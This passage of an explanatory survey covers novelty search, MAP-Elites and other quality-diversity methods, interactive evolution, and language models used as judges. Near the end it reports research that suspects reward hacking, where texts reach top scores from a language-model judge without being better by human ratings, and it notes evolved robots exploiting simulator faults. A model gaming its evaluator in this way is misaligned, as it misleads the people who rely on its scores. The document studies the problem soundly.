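| Two-legged robot: best distance | 13.7 m | 6.8 m | not tested |

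In the hard maze, selecting for fitness worked no better than choosing parents at random. A lack of genetic diversity probably does not explain this, because NEAT already includes a form of fitness sharing. Novelty search's successful runs in this maze took 35,109 evaluations on average, out of a limit of 250,000. Selection did not depend on the goal, but the robots could still sense the goal's direction, so an evolved network could steer by it.

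The walking result is less one-sided. Robots evolved by novelty search travelled 40 per cent further on average than those from fitness-based search, but results varied widely between runs. About 80 per cent of the novelty search runs produced a repeating gait, while more than 40 per cent of the fitness-based runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps.

The two walking searches also used different amounts of information. Novelty search used a position for every second, while the fitness function used only the total distance. Lehman and Stanley considered this fair because adding the other positions to the fitness function would have favoured a particular style of walking. This is reasonable, but some of the improvement may have come from the extra information rather than from dropping the objective.

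### Why it isn't random or exhaustive search

Selecting candidates for being different worked far better in both mazes than selecting them at random. If a network drives into the first wall, most small changes to it will produce another that does the same. Novelty search breeds from the few that stop somewhere else. Once robots have hit all the nearby walls, a new robot can score well only by getting past them. The population therefore gets better at navigating even though nothing rewards navigation.

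The search also doesn't have to try every possible network. If a network has 30 connections and each can take ten strengths, there are 10³⁰ possible networks, but a robot in a maze divided into 100 squares can stop in only 100 of them. Velez and Clune (2014), in *Novelty search creates robots with general skills for exploration*, use this distinction to answer the objection that novelty search will get lost in a vast space. The space of genotypes usually has many dimensions, but designers usually choose a space of behaviours with few. The maze's walls further limit the possible behaviours, and novelty search did much worse when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls.

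Lehman and Stanley also argued that NEAT searches in a sensible order, because it starts with small networks and so produces simple behaviours before complex ones. This order doesn't seem to be essential. Gomes and colleagues got about equally good results from a plain genetic algorithm that evolved networks of a fixed size, although this required choosing a suitable size.

### The thesis against objectives

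Stanley and Lehman took the argument well beyond computing in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. They argue that pursuing an ambitious objective tends to make it harder to achieve, because the steps that lead to it don't resemble it. Stanley told Quanta Magazine that if someone had gone back in time with a modern computer and persuaded the developers of vacuum tubes to work on laptops instead, we would have neither. He also said that humans evolved from flatworms, which had bilateral symmetry but not much intelligence, and nobody could have known that the symmetry would lead to humans.

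These examples are suggestive, but they include only successes. They leave out people who followed their interests and discovered nothing important. People have also reached ambitious objectives that they set in advance, such as landing on the Moon. Defenders of the thesis can reply that the necessary technology was already close, but then they need a way to tell beforehand which goals are close enough.

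Woolley and Stanley tested this idea in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*. They took images that people had found on Picbreeder without looking for them, and made each one the target of a new search with the same underlying algorithm. The searches failed to reproduce the images. This shows that an algorithm can fail to find an image when it is set as the target, even if the same algorithm produced it before. However, reproducing one particular image is a much stricter task than producing any recognisable car, and nobody would expect Picbreeder's users to find the same image twice either.

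Go-Explore, a game-playing system from outside evolutionary computation, gives some support for novelty search. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player explores an underground labyrinth, and points are too rare to guide ordinary learning programs. Go-Explore stored each new state it reached, defined by the player's location and possessions, along with the actions that led there. It then repeatedly returned to a stored state and explored at random from it. Quanta Magazine reports that Go-Explore beat both the best previous algorithms and the human world record. It still selected partly for performance, since it replaced a stored route whenever it found a faster one to the same state.

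*Abandoning Objectives* ends with the advice that "to achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them". Lehman and Stanley are more careful when they discuss their results. They write that they would be at fault if readers concluded that novelty search is "better" than searching for an objective. They want to show that a search can use other information as well. Their experiments support this narrower claim, since one would expect selecting for fitness to fail in a maze with dead ends near the goal.

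### Finding a solution and refining it

Once novelty search has found a solution, it doesn't select for better ones. It rewards a slightly faster walk no more than a slightly odder one. Suppose the search spreads robots evenly over the floor of a maze. If the engineer wants one to stop within half a unit of the goal instead of within five units, the target area is 100 times smaller, so the search needs about 100 times as many trials to hit it.

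Lehman and Stanley suggest that the designer could take the most promising results from novelty search and improve them with an ordinary fitness function. A search can also select for novelty and fitness at the same time. Lehman and Stanley cite Jean-Baptiste Mouret's replication of the maze experiment, in which novelty alone found solutions fastest, while novelty combined with fitness found more exact ones.

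Gomes and colleagues compared the methods more broadly, running each one 30 times in each of six mazes. Two combinations of novelty and fitness did best. One added the two scores with equal weight, and the other treated them as separate objectives. Both solved the mazes significantly more often than novelty or fitness alone. The version with separate objectives also explored the mazes almost as evenly as pure novelty search.

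To see why adding fitness and novelty scores can help, suppose both range from 0 to 1. A robot in a crowded dead end near the goal has a fitness of 0.9 and a novelty of 0.1, for a total of 1.0. A robot in an empty corridor further away has a fitness of 0.3 and a novelty of 0.9, for a total of 1.2, so the search leaves the dead end. If two robots are equally novel, the search picks the one closer to the goal. The benefit depends on the weights, though. When Gomes and colleagues gave novelty three quarters of the weight, the result was little better than with novelty alone.

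Another combination gave a novelty score of zero to every robot whose fitness was below the population's median. It did worse than pure novelty search in the most deceptive mazes. That makes sense, because robots on the right path in those mazes often have low fitness.

*Objectives Are All You Need* challenges the thesis more directly. Boldi and colleagues solved a deceptive maze by splitting the score into parts, while a search with a single undivided objective failed. In one version, each region of the maze had its own score, which gives the search information about where robots went, much as a novelty measure does. But the method also worked when they split the score by time, with one objective for each part of the run, and used no information about location. In response to Lehman and Stanley's closing advice, they propose that people also split their goals into parts and work on them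 in random order.

Their experiments show that, in this maze, adding everything up into one number caused part of the problem, along with having an objective. They compared the method only with MAP-Elites, so the results don't show that it beats novelty search.

### Explanations of why novelty search spreads out

Lehman and Stanley originally explained the archive as a memory that keeps the search from returning to areas it has already explored. But when they limited it to the 250 most recent entries, all 40 runs still solved the hard maze. Gomes and colleagues found that novelty search could do nearly as well with no archive, provided *k* was small. An archive of randomly chosen candidates also worked better than one that admitted only the most novel.

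Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, argue that returning to places already visited is often desirable and that the archive can make it possible. They say an important effect of the archive is to correct biases in exploration. For example, if most mutations send robots into the left-hand room, the archive will fill with endpoints from that room and their novelty will fall. A corridor on the right that only two robots have visited is then more novel, and the search returns to it. This would help explain why a random archive works well, since it contains the most records from places the search visits too often.

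Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, studied which candidates novelty search favours. They cite an earlier analysis in which the method tends towards sampling the space of behaviours evenly. To measure a candidate's evolvability, they generated thousands of mutated children and recorded how much of the space the children's behaviours covered and how evenly. They found that novelty search kept producing highly evolvable candidates long after it had reached the edges of the space. Because a place loses its novelty as it fills, lineages that can move elsewhere have an advantage.

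This hidden pressure is the opposite of the pressure for robustness to mutation in a fitness-based search. Candidates whose children behave differently are useful if the task may change, but an engineer who wants a gait that tolerates small manufacturing errors may prefer candidates whose children behave similarly.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly treat novelty as an addition to an objective. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes pursuing fitness and exploring new behaviour as complementary drivers of adaptation. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) distinguishes pure novelty search, which aims to collect novel solutions, from novelty-augmented optimisation, which adds a novelty score to the objective value. Its method for pure novelty search works on several tasks at once and finds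 more novel solutions than searching each task separately, but this is little evidence that the extra solutions are useful.

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) studies evolutionary searches in which a language model proposes the changes. Neither the average novelty of a model's solutions nor their novelty in the first generation predicted how well its search did. The successful searches tended to make frequent small improvements instead of rare large ones. This is evidence against relying on variety alone when a language model proposes the changes. It isn't a test of novelty search, though, because the study measured novelty in searches designed to improve a score.

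### What novelty search doesn't cure

Novelty search avoids deception, but it still relies on the evaluator to record each candidate's behaviour and check whether the candidate has reached the goal. A bug can affect both steps.

Suppose a fault in the simulator throws one robot 100 metres, while every other robot stops within 5 metres of the start. If novelty is measured with squared distances, the thrown robot scores at least 9,025, and no other robot can score more than about 100 against its neighbours. The search will therefore breed from the thrown robot. If the fault always throws robots to the same spot, they lose their advantage as more robots land there, whereas an exploit in a fitness-based search keeps its high score. But if small mutations change how far the robot flies, each new landing place counts as novel, and the search could spend the rest of the run on variations of the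 fault.

Random variation can cause a similar problem. A robot that stops in a different place in every trial because of motor noise may keep scoring as novel without having learnt anything.

The goal check is no more reliable than the simulator behind it. If a robot passes through a wall because the program missed a collision, and then stops within five units of the goal, novelty search will report a solution. Novelty search doesn't breed for high scores on the goal measure, so it selects less strongly for candidates that exploit errors in that measure than a fitness-based search would. But it rewards behaviours that no earlier candidate has shown, which the simulator is least likely to have been tested on.

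## What the designer must still specify without an objective

A designer who uses novelty search doesn't write a fitness function, but has to write a rule for deciding how different two candidates are. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that this rule, like a fitness function, "must be fitted to the domain". To evolve the walking robot this way, the engineer would have to supply:

- a behaviour characterisation, which is the list of measurements that describes what a robot did
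- a distance, which turns two of these descriptions into a single number
- some limit on the possible behaviours, so that the search doesn't spend all its time on useless differences
- a test for success, so that the program can stop when a robot walks.

A poor choice of behaviour description can do as much damage as an omission in a fitness function. If the engineer describes each robot only by where it stops, walking 1.6 metres counts as the same behaviour as diving 1.6 metres, so the search does not reward walking. If the engineer instead records which feet touch the floor at every moment, walking and diving count as different behaviours, but so do thousands of different rhythms of twitching while lying on the floor.

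The distance measure can also bring back part of the objective. In their experiment with the two-legged robot, Lehman and Stanley recorded how far the robot had moved after each second, squared that figure to match the fitness function, and summed the squared differences between robots. Robots at 0 and 1 metre have squared figures of 0 and 1, which adds 1 to the measure, while robots at 4 and 5 metres have squared figures of 16 and 25, which adds 81. The same one-metre difference therefore counted for far more when the robots were further from the start. Although the search did not explicitly reward walking far, squaring the figures probably favoured robots that did, and this may explain part of novelty search's lead in that experiment.

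### Changing the hard maze

Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs when it described each robot by where it stopped. Lehman and Stanley then varied the maze and the description to find out what this success depended on.

| Change | Result for novelty search |
|---|---|
| Removing two outer walls | Solved in 5 of 100 runs |
| Recording the robot's position 200 times per trial instead of once | No significant loss |
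| Rounding the stopping place to a square on a grid, with 24 grid sizes from 2 × 2 upwards | Solved in 956 of 960 runs within 500,000 evaluations |
| Describing a robot only by its fitness | Solved in 11 of 40 runs |

Removing the walls did the most harm. A robot that leaves the maze can reach a new place on the empty plane by changing direction slightly, without any skill at avoiding walls. If a maze covers 100 squares and a robot can drive up to 30 squares out from an opening in one side, it can reach about 1,400 squares outside, so more than 90 per cent of the places where it could stop have nothing to do with the maze. The walls had limited where the robot could go, and without them the designer has to set that limit. This result isn't a reason to go back to fitness, because the fitness-based search solved the open maze in only 2 of 100 runs.

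Recording the position 200 times gives each robot a description of 400 numbers. The search still solved the maze about as quickly as before, even though it could have spent its time on endless variations of the same route. Lehman and Stanley think this is because NEAT starts with small networks, which can't produce very erratic routes.

Coarse grids did little harm either. The worst was a 4 × 4 grid, on which the search could distinguish only 16 behaviours and took about three times as many evaluations as in the original experiment. The search has no basis for choosing between robots in the same square, but selection favours a robot as soon as it reaches a new square.

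Using fitness, here the distance from the goal, as the measure of behaviour groups robots less sensibly. If the goal is at (0,0), a robot at (3,4) and another at (−5,0) are both 5 units away, so they count as having the same behaviour, even if one is in a dead end and the other is on the correct path. Once the dead end has filled with robots, the one on the correct path no longer counts as novel. This version still did better than the fitness-based search. The paper reports that search's result as 4 of 40 runs here but 3 of 40 in its main comparison, and the difference from this version's 11 is statistically significant with either figure.

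The number of distinctions therefore matters less than which candidates the description treats as the same. Lehman and Stanley conclude that merging behaviours is harmful when it hides stepping stones, but they don't define stepping stones precisely enough for a designer to check in advance whether a description hides them.

### Which candidates can share a behaviour?

Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, propose a definition based on a candidate's descendants. Their descendant fitness probability is the chance that a genotype will have a descendant with a given fitness after a given number of generations. They assume that each candidate has one parent and differs from it only through mutation, so that the probability doesn't depend on the rest of the population.

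The calculation starts from *D*₀(*x*, *y*), which is 1 if *x* and *y* are the same genotype and 0 otherwise. The chance that *x* has descendant *y* after *K* generations is *D*ₖ(*x*, *y*) = Σ *D*ₖ₋₁(*x*, *z*) × Pr(*z* → *y*), where the sum runs over every genotype *z* and Pr(*z* → *y*) is the chance that *z* mutates into *y*. The chance of a descendant with fitness *f* is the sum of *D*ₖ(*x*, *y*) over all genotypes *y* with that fitness.

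In the four-bit trap, 1111 scores 4, and any other string scores 3 minus its number of ones. If mutation flips one random bit, a child of 1110 has a 1 in 4 chance of being 1111 and a 3 in 4 chance of having two ones and a score of 1. A child of 0111 has the same chances, and the two strings' prospects remain equal in all later generations. A child of 0000 always scores 2. A description of behaviour can therefore treat 1110 and 0111 as the same without losing anything, but it should distinguish both from 0000. Counting the ones does this, which is why it describes behaviour in the trap so well.

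| | Same prospects | Different prospects |
|---|---|---|
| **Different behaviours** | The search explores both, which wastes effort | The search can tell them apart |
| **Same behaviour** | A smaller search with no loss | A smaller search that may miss a stepping stone |

Kistemaker and Whiteson tested these ideas on a 100 by 100 grid. Each candidate was a set of four points that all started in one corner, and the task was to get the first point to the opposite corner. The other three were irrelevant. When the description included all four points, 29 of 70 runs had not succeeded after two million evaluations. When it included only the first, the search needed about 63,000 evaluations on average.

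They then folded the grid along the diagonal from start to goal, so that the points (10,60) and (60,10) counted as the same behaviour. These points have equal prospects of reaching the goal, and the average fell to about 27,000 evaluations. Folding the grid along the other diagonal produced a space of the same size, but only 6 of 70 runs succeeded. That fold puts the starting corner on top of the goal, so a candidate that reaches the goal counts as behaving the same as one that has never moved.

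Merging neighbouring squares never helped, because the search already treated them as similar. It slowed the search when the merged squares were larger than the typical mutation, because a candidate then had to cross a square by a series of random steps with no reward on the way. With mutations of up to 3 units, squares 2 units wide made no difference, but squares 5 units wide slowed the search.

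Kistemaker and Whiteson offer another explanation for why the 400 numbers did no harm in the hard maze. They compared recording one position with recording eight. In the hard maze, a robot's earlier positions correlated strongly with its final one, so the extra seven added little and made no significant difference to the results. In the medium maze, the correlation was weaker and a single position worked better. But in a third maze with many narrow corridors, a single position worked much worse, although the correlation was only slightly higher than in the medium maze. They suspect that many robots got stuck at the same places after taking different routes, and that the route affected how good their descendants would be.

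Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a real problem, because that would require knowing the fitness of every possible descendant. Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that finding a good description "may be as difficult as solving the optimization problem itself". That seems too pessimistic for mazes, where describing robots by where they stopped worked well on nearly every grid size without any such calculation. They also claim, more modestly and more plausibly, that the designer has to know which features of behaviour affect fitness but not how. An engineer may know that position matters in a maze without knowing which way a robot should go.

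### Learning the description from examples

A program can also learn which features matter. Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen did this with randomly generated mazes in *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search* (2016). They began with a very general description that recorded how often the robot turned left, turned right or moved forward for each possible sensor reading. With ten on-or-off sensors, that is 1,024 readings × 3 actions = 3,072 numbers.

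They ran novelty search with this description on a set of training mazes. From each run that solved its maze, they kept the behaviour of the first robot and the successful one. They then weighted each number in the description by its average difference between the first and successful robots, raised to a power that they set to 8 in the tests. If one number typically changes by 0.6 and another by 0.1, the first gets about 1.7 million times the weight of the second, so the new description uses only a small part of the old one.

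Most of the ten largest learned weights belonged to moves that went against heading straight for the goal, which makes sense because a robot needs such moves in a maze with dead ends. On thousands of new mazes of each of six types, novelty search solved more mazes with these weights than with the stopping place or the general description, and more than a fitness-based search did.

The choice of training mazes determined what the search ignored. Two of the six maze types had a forest outside and an opening that let robots wander into it, and the robots had extra sensors for trees. When Meyerson and colleagues trained the description on enclosed mazes, no robot ever met a tree, so the numbers for trees never changed and got no weight. In the open mazes, the search then did not reward new ways of reacting to trees, and it performed very well. It performed less well when the training mazes were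 open.

Ignoring the trees helped because they had nothing to do with the task. If the task had been to reach a particular tree, the same training would have removed the measurements the search needed most. The designer no longer has to choose the features by hand, but must still provide a test for success, because the method learns only from runs that solved their mazes, and must choose training mazes that are easy enough to solve using the general description.

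AURORA, which Antoine Cully introduced in 2019, doesn't need successful examples. It trains a neural network to compress recordings of what candidates do into a few numbers and rebuild the recordings from them. Those numbers become the description, and the program retrains the network as the search produces new behaviour. The recordings take the place of the training mazes. A network trained to rebuild camera images as accurately as possible tends to preserve whatever changes the most pixels. If a curtain moves behind a robot pushing a small puck, the description may distinguish the curtain's positions better than the puck's.

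### Setting a minimum

Another way to limit the search is to require every candidate to pass a simple test. Lehman and Stanley took this idea from nature, where all organisms must reproduce to continue their lineages but can otherwise live in very different ways. In minimal criteria novelty search, which they introduced in 2010, a candidate that fails the test gets a novelty score of zero, and the others compete on novelty as usual. In two maze experiments, this method found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or a fitness-based search.

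For the maze with missing walls, the designer could require a robot to stop inside the original boundary. Robots that stopped outside it would then score nothing, so the requirement would limit the search as the walls did.

The criterion is a fitness function with only two values, so it can fail in the same ways as other fitness functions. If none of the first 200 walking robots passes, they all score zero and the search has the bootstrap problem. A criterion based on progress can also bring deception back, as it did when Gomes and colleagues gave no novelty score to robots with below-median fitness. But a criterion creates less pressure to exploit its loopholes than an ordinary score does. A robot that has to stay upright can pass by standing still, but once several robots have done that, standing still is no longer novel.

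*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) describes a search that keeps the minimal criterion but drops the behaviour characterisation and the archive. Robots and mazes evolve together. Roughly, a robot may reproduce if it can solve one of the current mazes, and a maze may reproduce if some robot can solve it. A single run produced a wide range of mazes and of robots that could solve them. The designer no longer has to define what makes two behaviours different, but must still decide what a maze can look like, how mutation alters it and what counts as solving it. These choices favour no particular maze, so the method is better suited to producing a variety of solvable problems than to solving one given problem.

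### The best of each kind

Quality diversity methods bring performance back without letting all the candidates compete with each other. Their aim is to find the best candidate of each of many kinds. In the method called MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in detail, the designer chooses a performance measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few dimensions, such as its height and weight. The designer also divides each dimension into intervals, which gives a grid of cells. The search then works as follows:

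1. The program creates some random candidates, runs each one, and records its performance and its position on the dimensions.
2. It puts each candidate into the matching cell. If two belong in the same cell, it keeps the better one.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of the candidate there.
4. It runs the copy and finds the cell where it belongs, which may be different from its parent's.
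5. If that cell is empty or holds a worse candidate, the copy takes the place. Otherwise the program discards it.
6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 until it reaches a limit, such as a number of evaluations.

The result is a map of the best robot found for each combination of height and weight. An empty cell can mean that no such robot is possible or only that the search didn't find one.

In the four-bit trap, a map with one cell for each number of ones keeps 1110 even though that string scores 0, because it competes only with other strings that have three ones. Once the cells for zero to three ones are full, the program picks the string with three ones a quarter of the time, and a quarter of that string's children are 1111. Each new child therefore has a 1 in 16 chance of solving the trap.

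Candidates in one cell can also be ancestors of good candidates in another. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which searching all the cells together gave better results in each cell than searching each one separately. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) suggest in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that this happens because the best candidates of different kinds have a lot in common and probably occupy a small part of the space of genotypes. If so, changing one good design is more likely to produce another than starting from scratch.

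The designer must specify more for this method than for a fitness function or novelty search alone, because it needs both a score and a description. The description can limit the damage from a faulty score. If Krcah had used body height as a dimension when he evolved jumpers, his motionless towers would have filled the cells for tall creatures, but the short creatures that jumped would have kept their own cells. This protection works only if the dimensions happen to separate exploits from legitimate solutions. If any creature could use a simulator fault, exploits would fill the whole map.

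*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. The performance measure was walking speed, and each of the six dimensions was the share of time that one foot spent on the ground, recorded as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. Five values for each of six legs give 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. After 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks on one computer, a map held about 13,000 gaits. A seventh dimension with five values would have raised the number of cells to 78,125.

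The dimensions also helped the robot adapt after it was damaged. The robot tried the gait with the highest predicted speed on the map, measured its real speed, and then adjusted the predictions for gaits close to it on the map. It repeated this until a gait reached at least 90 per cent of the highest speed still predicted. If a leg was missing, one bad trial could therefore lower the predictions for many gaits that relied on that leg. The robot typically found a gait of about 0.21 metres per second, compared with 0.04 for a standard hand-designed gait. Across four kinds of damage, it needed about eight trials and one minute.

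Foot contact suits this purpose well because gaits that use a broken leg in similar ways probably fail together. But Cully and colleagues got qualitatively similar results with other descriptions, even when they picked six measurements at random from a list of 63. This is good evidence that the designer doesn't have to find the ideal dimensions. However, somebody still had to write the list and choose a purpose for which many different gaits would be useful.

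### Elbows and a disabled gripper

The search filled one cell in the robot's map that the team had assumed would stay empty. The cell required each of the robot's six feet to be on the ground 0 per cent of the time, and the team expected no robot to fit it because a robot can't walk without touching the ground. The robot that filled it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, with its feet in the air. It began the trial on its feet, but the simulator didn't count foot contact in the first few tenths of a second.

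The gait met the written description exactly, although nobody had thought of it. The team welcomed it because they wanted as many different ways of walking as possible, in case damage ruled out the usual ones. A robot with six broken feet, for example, might well need to walk on its elbows. The gait came from a simulation, so it might not have worked on the real robot, but the robot would have physically tested it before settling on it.

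Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites with a robot arm that had to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. With a working gripper, the arm learnt to pick up the box and to throw it into a basket. The team then disabled the gripper so it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the search found movements that struck the box against the gripper and forced the fingers open, after which they held the box firmly. The arm could again carry it to many places.

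This was a legitimate way to move the box, and it can be explained without a fault in the simulator. But the team had disabled the gripper to find out what the arm could do without grasping, and the new movements defeated that purpose. They would have been useful to a factory that wanted its arm to keep working after the gripper's motor failed, just as the use of elbows was useful to Cully's team. Neither the score nor the dimensions required pushing, so any way of getting the box to a new place was rewarded. To study pushing alone, the experimenters could have removed the fingers or rejected every movement that opened them.

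## People and models as judges in place of a formula

A person watching the disabled robot arm could have rejected every movement that forced its gripper open, even without having anticipated that trick. Having somebody judge the candidates directly is attractive because nobody has to turn the goal into a formula, as long as the judge can recognise a good candidate.

### Choosing the parents by eye

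In interactive evolution, a person replaces the fitness function. The program shows a few candidates, the person picks or rates them, and the program breeds the next set from the favourites. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveys its use in graphic art, music, industrial design and the fitting of hearing aids. A hearing aid wearer can say which of two settings sounds better, but neither the wearer nor an engineer could write the rule behind that choice as a formula.

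A person can also change the goal during the search. The Picbreeder user who bred a car from an alien face wasn't looking for a car until he saw something like wheels.

The main limit on human judges is fatigue. A run of 100,000 evaluations would take a person about 139 hours at five seconds each. A Picbreeder user who views 20 screens of 15 images sees only 300. Interactive searches therefore have to use small populations and few generations. Tired people may also judge less consistently, so a design that would have won early in a session could lose later.

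One remedy is to train a model to predict the user's ratings, but at the start it has no ratings to learn from. Henmi, Iwashita and Takagi, in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation with Evaluation Characteristics of Multi-IEC Users*, propose using models of earlier users to speed up a new user's search. How well this works should depend on how similar the new user's tastes are to theirs.

### Models that predict a costly evaluation

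Engineers use the same idea when the evaluation is expensive for a computer. If simulating the air flow around a wing takes ten minutes, 100,000 simulations take almost two years. A surrogate model is a cheap substitute that predicts the result. A typical search with one goes as follows:

1. The program simulates a small sample of designs.
2. It fits a model that predicts a design's score from its shape.
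3. It searches for designs with high predicted scores.
4. It simulates some of the most promising designs, adds the results to the data and fits the model again.

With 500 real simulations, this takes about three and a half days plus prediction time. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), Bradley, Dai and colleagues credit Adam Gaier and colleagues with bringing surrogates into quality diversity in 2017. A 2020 method also predicted each candidate's behaviour, and therefore its cell in the grid.

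A surrogate makes errors, and a search on predicted scores will favour designs that the surrogate overrates. The fourth step corrects many of these errors because it tests the designs the search has picked. If the surrogate predicts far too little drag for an unusual wing, the simulation reveals the error, and the next surrogate is more accurate for similar wings. But the correction is only as accurate as the simulator. When the surrogate predicts a person's taste, the program has to ask that person to judge the designs.

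### Learning which differences matter

Quality diversity methods such as MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each kind, normally require the designer to define what makes two candidates different in kind. The method in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead learns this from comparisons in which a judge sees three candidates and says whether the second or the third is more like the first.

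The program describes each candidate by a list of features and compresses the list to a few numbers, which serve as the dimensions of the grid. It adjusts the compression until distances on the grid agree with the judge's answers. If the judge says that candidate 1 is more like 2 than like 3, the training penalty is

max(0, *m* + *D*(*z*₁, *z*₂) − *D*(*z*₁, *z*₃)),

where *z*ᵢ is the position of candidate *i* on the grid, *D* is distance and *m* is a safety margin. Suppose *m* is 1, and the program has placed candidate 1 at a distance of 3 from candidate 2 and 2 from candidate 3. The penalty is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2. If training changes the distances to 1 and 2.5, the penalty falls to zero.

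The first comparisons use random candidates, which are mostly poor. As the search finds better ones, the judge compares those, and the program adjusts the dimensions and continues from its current candidates. Ding and colleagues compared this method with collecting all the judgements at the start, and with AURORA, which learns its dimensions without any judge. One task was to find joint settings that take a robot arm to as many points as possible, and the other was to reach as many parts of a maze as possible. The table gives the sum of the best score in each cell of a grid based on true positions, on a scale of 0 to 100.

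| Source of the dimensions | Arm: everything found | Arm: final collection | Maze: everything found | Maze: final collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA (best of four versions in each column) | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
| Judgements collected once | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| Judgements collected repeatedly | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| True positions | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Repeated judgements made the search almost as productive as knowing the true positions. But they didn't always produce a better final collection. In the maze, the final collections from the three methods with learned dimensions were about equally good.

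In these two tasks, a program rather than a person answered each question by calculating which positions were closer, so the answers contained no mistakes. The experiments show that the method can recover a known measure from comparisons, but not how well it works with people who disagree or get tired.

In a third task, the search used the image generator Stable Diffusion to find varied pictures that matched a caption. A model trained on people's judgements of similarity guided the search. By that model's measure, the pictures differed more than the best-matching ones from an equal number of random attempts, with an average distance of 0.517 against 0.405. This comparison is biased towards the new method, because the same model guided the search and measured the result. In a blind survey of users, which is better evidence, 67 per cent found the new method's pictures more varied and 25 per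 cent the random ones, while 58 per cent preferred the new method's set and 32 per cent the random set.

*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar method, which also produced results that were more varied according to the judge's preferences than those from learning from data alone. In both methods, the judge decides only which differences count, and a formula or another model still scores quality.

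### Language models as judges of writing

Bradley and colleagues replaced that formula too. Their method is MAP-Elites with a language model that writes new texts based on earlier ones, rates their quality and classifies them. Nobody has a good formula for a story's quality or genre. For stories about a spy and a politician, the program gave the model a yes-or-no question about quality and used the probabilities of the two answers as the score. It placed each story between romance and horror in the same way.

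By the model's own ratings, this method clearly beat every simpler one tested, including a plain one that showed the model the same three hand-written examples each time and collected what it wrote. People saw hardly any difference between the evolved texts and the plain method's. Six raters, all co-authors or colleagues, scored a sample of texts without knowing which method had produced them. On a measure that combines quality and variety, the evolved texts scored 0.772 and the plain method's 0.767. The plain method's texts were rated slightly higher on average, at 4.1 out of 5 against 3.9.

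Human ratings generally rose with the model's scores, but among texts that the model scored between 0.995 and 1, the score no longer predicted how people rated them. Bradley and colleagues suspect reward hacking, where some phrasing raises the model's score without making the text better.

Two other comparisons support this suspicion. In the first, the search started from texts the model had written rather than from the three hand-written examples. The model's ratings of the final collections were about as high as before, but the average human rating fell from 3.9 to 2.2. The hand-written examples had evidently supplied qualities of good writing that the model didn't require for a high rating.

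In the second comparison, a cruder judge scored opinion pieces by how close their meaning was to the sentence "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The top-scoring texts were very similar to that sentence. Across four versions of the search, people rated these texts between 1.3 and 2.3 out of 5. They rated the language model's choices between 1.7 and 4.3, and higher than the cruder judge's in every version. The language model seems to have been harder to exploit, though the samples were small, with five texts for each search.

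The language model was more reliable at sorting texts into kinds. It agreed with a human rater 73 per cent of the time, as often as two human raters agreed with each other. But the designer still has to choose the kinds. When Bradley and colleagues asked for stories ranging from a heroic spy to a heroic politician, many of the stories concentrated on the hero and neglected what happened between the spy and the politician. A person who wanted such stories would care about that, but neither question to the model had mentioned it.

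### Judging which tasks are interesting

Novelty search can reward differences that nobody cares about, and programs that choose their own training tasks have the same problem. These programs often pick tasks on which the learner's success rate is changing, since these are neither too easy nor too hard, but a learner can make progress forever on trivial variations. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) asked a language model which tasks were interesting, given what the learner could already do, and gave the learner almost no practice on the rest. It trained the learners by reinforcement learning instead of evolution.

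Their main test was a simplified version of the game Minecraft. It had 15 tasks they considered interesting, 90 boring ones such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 impossible ones. They also used a small grid world and a simulated kitchen.

| Tasks learned | Random choice | Choice by progress | Progress and the model's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft-like game, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
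| Minecraft-like game, interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Grid world | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In the game and the grid world, the model's judgement was nearly as useful as a perfect list of the interesting tasks. However, the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring, and the test was fairly easy, since most people would agree that collecting seven pieces of wood is much like collecting one. In the kitchen, the model invented the tasks, while the other two methods had to use randomly generated ones that were mostly too difficult. The model's advantage there came at least partly from proposing sensible tasks, whether or not they were interesting.

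Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, used language models for almost every step. One call to a model proposes a task in words, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. Another writes the code for the simulated world, the reward and a test of success. A third compares the task with similar ones in an archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly new. A simulated robot then trains on the task. If the robot fails, the program changes the reward or simplifies the world and tries again, up to a limit. In one short run, the robots learnt 16 tasks and failed at six, and the model rejected one as uninteresting.

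Removing the judgement of interest made the tasks less varied, as measured by a separate model that compares texts. Each version was run only three times, and even a result where all three runs of one version beat all three of another would occur by chance one time in 20. The full system also did better on a measure of progress that counts tasks that are solvable, solved and interesting. But a language model decides which tasks are interesting, so this measure can't show whether people would agree.

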